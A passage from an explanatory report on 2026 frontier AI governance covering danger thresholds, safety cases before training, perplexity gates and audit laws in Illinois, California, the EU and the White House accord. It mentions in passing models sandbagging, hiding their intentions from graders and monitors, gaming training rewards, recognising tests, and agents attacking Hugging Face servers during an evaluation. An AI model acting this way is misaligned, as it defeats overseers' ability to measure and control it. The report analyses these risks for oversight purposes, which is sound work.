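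A biology exam can help rule out this danger while models still do badly, because a model that lacks basic knowledge can't replace a specialist. Once models get nearly every question right, the exam can no longer rule the danger out, but the high score doesn't show that the danger is real. Nobody can safely run the complete test, which would mean building the weapon. Anthropic therefore has to rely on expert judgement about whether the model's help would replace a specialist's, perhaps supported by trials of harmless steps in the process. Experts who have seen the same answers can still disagree about this.

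A lower threshold covers known weapons and people with only basic training. Anthropic avoids much of the difficulty at this threshold by promising to keep its existing protections, such as classifiers that block dangerous answers, regardless of the latest test results.

A model reaches the policy's threshold for AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as met if AI progress doubles in speed, making two years' progress in one, and automation is a plausible main reason. This doubling is easy to misjudge because gains compound. If effective computing power, which combines more computation with better algorithms, grows ninefold in a normal year, it has to grow 81-fold in a doubled year. A 27-fold gain is one and a half times the normal rate, not three times, because 27 is 9 raised to the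 power of 1.5.

Common kinds of evidence may not show whether this threshold has been met. A staff survey might find that researchers feel twice as productive, but Anthropic notes that doubling their productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Experiments may still have to wait for computing power, for example. Internal records of each model generation are closer to what the threshold describes, but they have to be compared with the progress Anthropic would have made without AI. Once nearly everyone uses AI, the company can only estimate that baseline. If its estimate is too high, it will miss a real acceleration.

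Anthropic also warns that AI systems at this level might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate it. It plans to have at least one disinterested outside party review its report on these matters. That reviewer would need the company's internal data, since a published benchmark score would be weak evidence of whether research had sped up.

### Precaution or judgement

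OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had a Critical ability, and acted as though it did. METR concluded from other evidence that Sol was below the threshold, although it could not measure Sol's time horizon. Both responses can be reasonable, depending on how likely the danger is and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

If missing a dangerous model would do 50 times as much damage as delaying a safe one, precaution is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. If a miss would do only four times as much damage, the chance must exceed 20%. The expert assessments that accompanied Astra's early results pointed towards danger, so a chance well above 2% was plausible. For Sol, the other benchmarks and the trend suggested that the model had not reached the threshold.

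The phrase "cannot rule out" leaves out this calculation. A company with a poor enough test can never rule anything out, so it has to decide how much doubt it will accept, preferably before testing.

When an automated monitor reports that a model has probably broken an important security boundary, OpenAI gives on-call staff 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work, even if nobody has proved that the model did something wrong. Its framework treats uncertainty similarly when a model may be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI must then either bring out the model's full ability or use a cautious upper estimate of it.

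A good test result is less likely to settle a release decision than a bad one. Passing its alignment tests removed one reason to refuse Astra's release, but OpenAI still had to consider criminal use, false alarms and how far to trust the tests. GPT-6.1 Astra failed some of the same kind of tests, and that was enough for OpenAI to refuse its release.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that releasing a system in a particular way would be safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to industries where failures can kill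 people.

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. To argue that a training run will not harm outsiders, OpenAI might claim that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would catch an attempt, and that the model is unlikely to try. OpenAI would need evidence for each claim and would also have to explain why the three together are enough.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the evidence OpenAI wants. Staff and AI agents would clean up the training tasks so that models don't earn rewards for cheating. Developers would measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and the run could not go ahead if that rate exceeded a set limit. Records of the agents' actions would go into storage that nobody can alter. Automatic graders would not see a model's written reasoning, because a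 model that earns rewards for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions.

Requiring a safety case improves on a gate that only looks for a bad test result. If nobody has tested for a certain danger, an ordinary gate lets the run continue, but a safety case has a visible gap. In its guidelines, OpenAI also asks for a list of remaining risks and asks dissenting staff to explain in advance how the run could go wrong. The requirement also applies at a useful stage, since the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal evaluation, and a check before public release would have come too late.

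A set of separate safeguards can look much stronger than it is if the safeguards can fail together. If monitoring, alignment and security each failed in 10% of dangerous situations, and did so independently, all three would fail in only one situation in 1,000. But a model that had learned to hide its intentions could defeat the alignment tests and the monitors at once, leaving only security, which would fail in one situation in ten.

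The proposal also leaves the decision to people with an interest in continuing. According to Mowshowitz, the guidelines call for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would also require approval from the board and members of the technical staff. Two of the three approvers are responsible for research that a pause would delay, so an outside reviewer would make the approval more credible.

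Long (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and describing the conditions in which people will use it, usually concentrating on intended use. He argues that it is unclear how to set that boundary and describe those conditions for a highly capable AI system, or whether the methods would still work. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the difficulty, because the servers the agents attacked would have been outside any sensible boundary for a cybersecurity test. Engineers can still make a strong case for a narrow claim, such as that a computer has no internet connection, but the method is much less suited to showing that a model has no harmful intentions.

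OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations. Its September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not deployment. By November it reported that it had introduced safety cases, along with reviews before each stage of development.

Good documents also require time and a company that takes them seriously. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned shortly after the proposal. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports his argument that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* adds that Robinson was the lead writer of the Astra report. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.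 Robinson's account is one person's view, but he saw how the company assembled its evidence, and a safety case written in the same rush would have the same defects.

### The proposal to use perplexity as a gate

Around the beginning of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. InfoCom reports that companies would have to prove their safeguards were sufficient each time their models were about to pass an agreed limit on ability. Common standards would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, which Anthropic gave as its reason for no longer promising to pause alone. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits.

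OpenAI prefers to set them using perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 16 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 16 equally likely continuations.

A model's perplexity depends on how its developer divides the text into tokens. Suppose a model needs 1,000 bits of information to predict a passage. If the passage has 250 tokens, that is 4 bits per token and a perplexity of 2⁴, or 16. If another developer divides the same passage into 400 tokens, an equally good model has 2.5 bits per token and a perplexity of about 5.7. A shared limit of 10 would therefore cover only one of the two models. Developers can correct for this by measuring uncertainty per character, but they would also have to agree on which text to use.

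OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could use such techniques to make a model much more capable while hardly changing its perplexity, so the model would never reach the limit. OpenAI has published results for its own models, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

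Unlike an ordinary leaderboard, this gate would give developers a reason to make their models look less capable, because a better score brings the next safety requirement closer. Contamination would make a model reach the limit too early, which is the safer error. The greater danger is that a developer tests its model on unusually difficult text, so the model stays below a limit it should already have passed.

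## Audit laws and the White House accord: what an outside audit permits

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their outside evaluators in autumn 2026 and can decline to renew the arrangements. A law can make outside audits compulsory. It may only require the company to publish a report, or it may make an audit a condition of release, let the company use the audit as a defence in court, or give a regulator grounds to take a model off the market. None of the American measures of 2026 described below makes release depend on passing an audit. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale, but a developer does not need its approval before release.

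### Illinois: a yearly audit of the company's own rules

Illinois became the third US state to regulate the largest AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require outside audits of them, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

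Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each of these companies must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares would presumably count, but it is less clear whether the term covers free model access, which METR accepts from AI companies. No state body approves the auditor, so a company can replace a strict one after a critical report.

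The audit checks whether the company complies with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk, which means the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The company must publish a framework for assessing and reducing such risks and follow it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model.

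Because the company writes the framework and sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, a good audit supports only the claim that the company substantially followed its own rules. It doesn't establish that the rules were strict enough or that the model is safe. In a case like GPT-6 Astra's, an auditor could check whether OpenAI had followed its procedure for a Critical model. The Act doesn't require the auditor to answer the harder question of whether tests on a few systems were enough evidence for that classification.

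The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking. The Act doesn't explicitly give the auditor a right to interview staff. Its whistleblower section protects certain employees who report dangers or violations to state or federal authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor as a recipient of such reports. An employee in the position of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed would therefore be more clearly protected when talking to the Attorney General than to the auditor.

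The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The state may request the report, subject to the same redactions.

#### What happens after a bad audit

An unfavorable audit does not stop a release. The auditor describes any serious departures from the rules and recommends improvements, and the Attorney General can sue if the company has broken its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The smallest company the Act covers, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in $1 million in about 18 hours.

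The timing also limits what the audit can influence. A yearly audit could easily come long after a decision made as quickly as the one on Astra. Illinois law, unlike the US weapons law, also does not require an independent report before the main decision.

The Act does contain one condition of release. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not test results. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

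### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors but don't require AI companies to use them. The final text of the first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which assess the risks of AI systems. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but it must be independent of that company's management and operations.

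An organisation that applies to become an IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The state can suspend or remove an IVO for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor work. Each IVO must also report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and relevant funding, but the law does not require the report to include audit results.

The second law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This definition would probably exclude a test that only measures a model's abilities, such as METR's measurement of a model's time horizon.

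AB 1405 has more detailed independence rules than the Illinois Act:

- An auditor can't evaluate its own work, including any system it materially helped to design or operate for the client.
- Nobody may look for a job with the client while taking part in the audit.
- Anyone who held a relevant job with the client in the previous 12 months can't work on the audit.

The first rule would matter for an organisation like Apollo, which helped develop a training method with OpenAI and later agreed to assess OpenAI's training. An earlier draft also banned auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them negotiate for a job as soon as their part in the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes for an offer still has a reason to be lenient.

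The auditor gives its report to the client and must state what it could not examine. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, but a company that fails an audit faces no penalty under either California law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that she expects further audit requirements and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". The two laws are probably best understood as preparation for such requirements, since a state needs auditors it can hold to account before it makes audits compulsory.

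### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority more control over the test. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to check compliance when the company's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk from one of the most capable models. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts, who must be independent of AI developers.

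The company therefore doesn't choose who evaluates its model, and the evaluation can cover the model itself as well as the paperwork. If the Commission considers it necessary, Article 93 lets it ask the company to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

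A company may release a model before the Commission has tested it, so the Commission's evaluation is still not a gate in the usual sense. The power works more like a product recall and depends on the Commission noticing a problem. The Commission also needs staff who can test a frontier model well enough to defend the result against the developer's objections.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must also give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) attributes this point to AVERI, an auditing organisation led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage.

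### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

The federal government has mostly relied on requests. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that requests a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A draft had requested 90 days. Officials can use the month to test a model, but access alone does not let them block its release.

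The White House also decided not to publish its framework for evaluating models, although it had reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' concern that this could let Washington quietly decide who gets a head start. Keeping test questions secret would be easier to justify than keeping the procedure secret, because a secret procedure mainly disadvantages smaller companies if officials discuss it with the largest ones.

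The one-page accord that Trump presented on 29 September encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so a company that ignores it or fails an audit breaks no law. It does not specify who should fund the evaluators, how much they may see or to whom they should report. Each company can therefore decide these points itself, as OpenAI did when it linked its four evaluator agreements to the accord.

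In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which could give evaluators a legal role. One of its main provisions concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped draft the language, has proposed that the government license IVOs to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told one of the sponsors that the company supported the IVO provision. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

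The table shows which legal effects each measure has.

| Measure | Duty to report | Condition of release | Protection from liability | Power to stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, a yearly audit with a redacted public report | Only a filing of company details and a fee | None | No express power |
| California SB 813 | IVOs report on their methods and funding | None | None guaranteed, but an audit is relevant evidence | None |
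| California AB 1405 | Auditors report to their clients | None | None | None, but the state can remove an auditor from the register |
| EU AI Act | Companies must supply information on request | No prior approval | None | Yes |
| White House accord | None in law | None | None | None |

### Should passing an audit protect a company in court?

Early versions of SB 813 offered companies much more legal protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a March 2025 version that gave a company civil immunity for harm caused by a model if a private body designated by the Attorney General had certified the model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records another early version, in which a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The signed law has neither provision.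 In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is relevant but not conclusive.

This kind of protection gives companies a reason to pay for audits, but also a reason to pursue the certificate without fixing the faults an audit should find. Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth $50 million to a developer. Fixing a dangerous fault would cost $30 million, while preparing the documents and test answers that the auditor looks for would cost $5 million. If the auditor can't tell whether the fault has been fixed, the developer has a financial reason to prepare for the audit and leave the fault in place, and the people it harms may lose their claim.

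Competition among auditors makes this worse. If each of ten auditors has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, a developer that tries all ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one approval. A law that shields developers from lawsuits if they pass an audit should therefore at least require them to disclose every audit they commissioned, including those they abandoned.

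The usual reply is that audits without consequences change little. A developer with no liability to avoid might spend neither the $30 million nor the $5 million. Under the White House accord, it could receive a damning report and release the model the next day. Publishing the report puts some pressure on the company because customers and insurers may react, but they see only the redacted version.

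Both arguments have force, but an audit can have consequences other than immunity. Fines also give companies a reason to game an audit, but a company that escapes a fine can still be sued, which immunity would prevent. SB 813's final wording is a sensible compromise because a court can ask what the auditor examined and who paid for it. But the wording refers only to an audit having taken place, not to its result, so courts will have to decide how much weight to give a pass. The Commission's power to restrict a model has a further advantage because the company can't choose a lenient evaluator.

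### Who would do the audits

Compulsory audits need enough competent, independent auditors. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC. Illinois lets an audit firm hire outside technical experts as contractors, and California exempts licensed accountants from several of AB 1405's rules if they follow their profession's standards. Accounting firms could therefore take on much of the work. They know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, but judging whether a dangerous-capability test was sound requires different skills.

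Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large AI companies for revenue may start "rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. Illinois and California ban tying an auditor's pay to the result, but an auditor can still lose next year's contract over a critical report. Anthropic, which is paying Accenture for its evaluation work, believes the funding for such work should eventually come from governments or a shared pool.

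Illinois already has part of what such a pool would need, because it charges large developers a share of the state's costs of running the Act. If the state also collected the auditors' fees this way and assigned an auditor to each company, an auditor who criticised a company would no longer depend on that company for the next contract.
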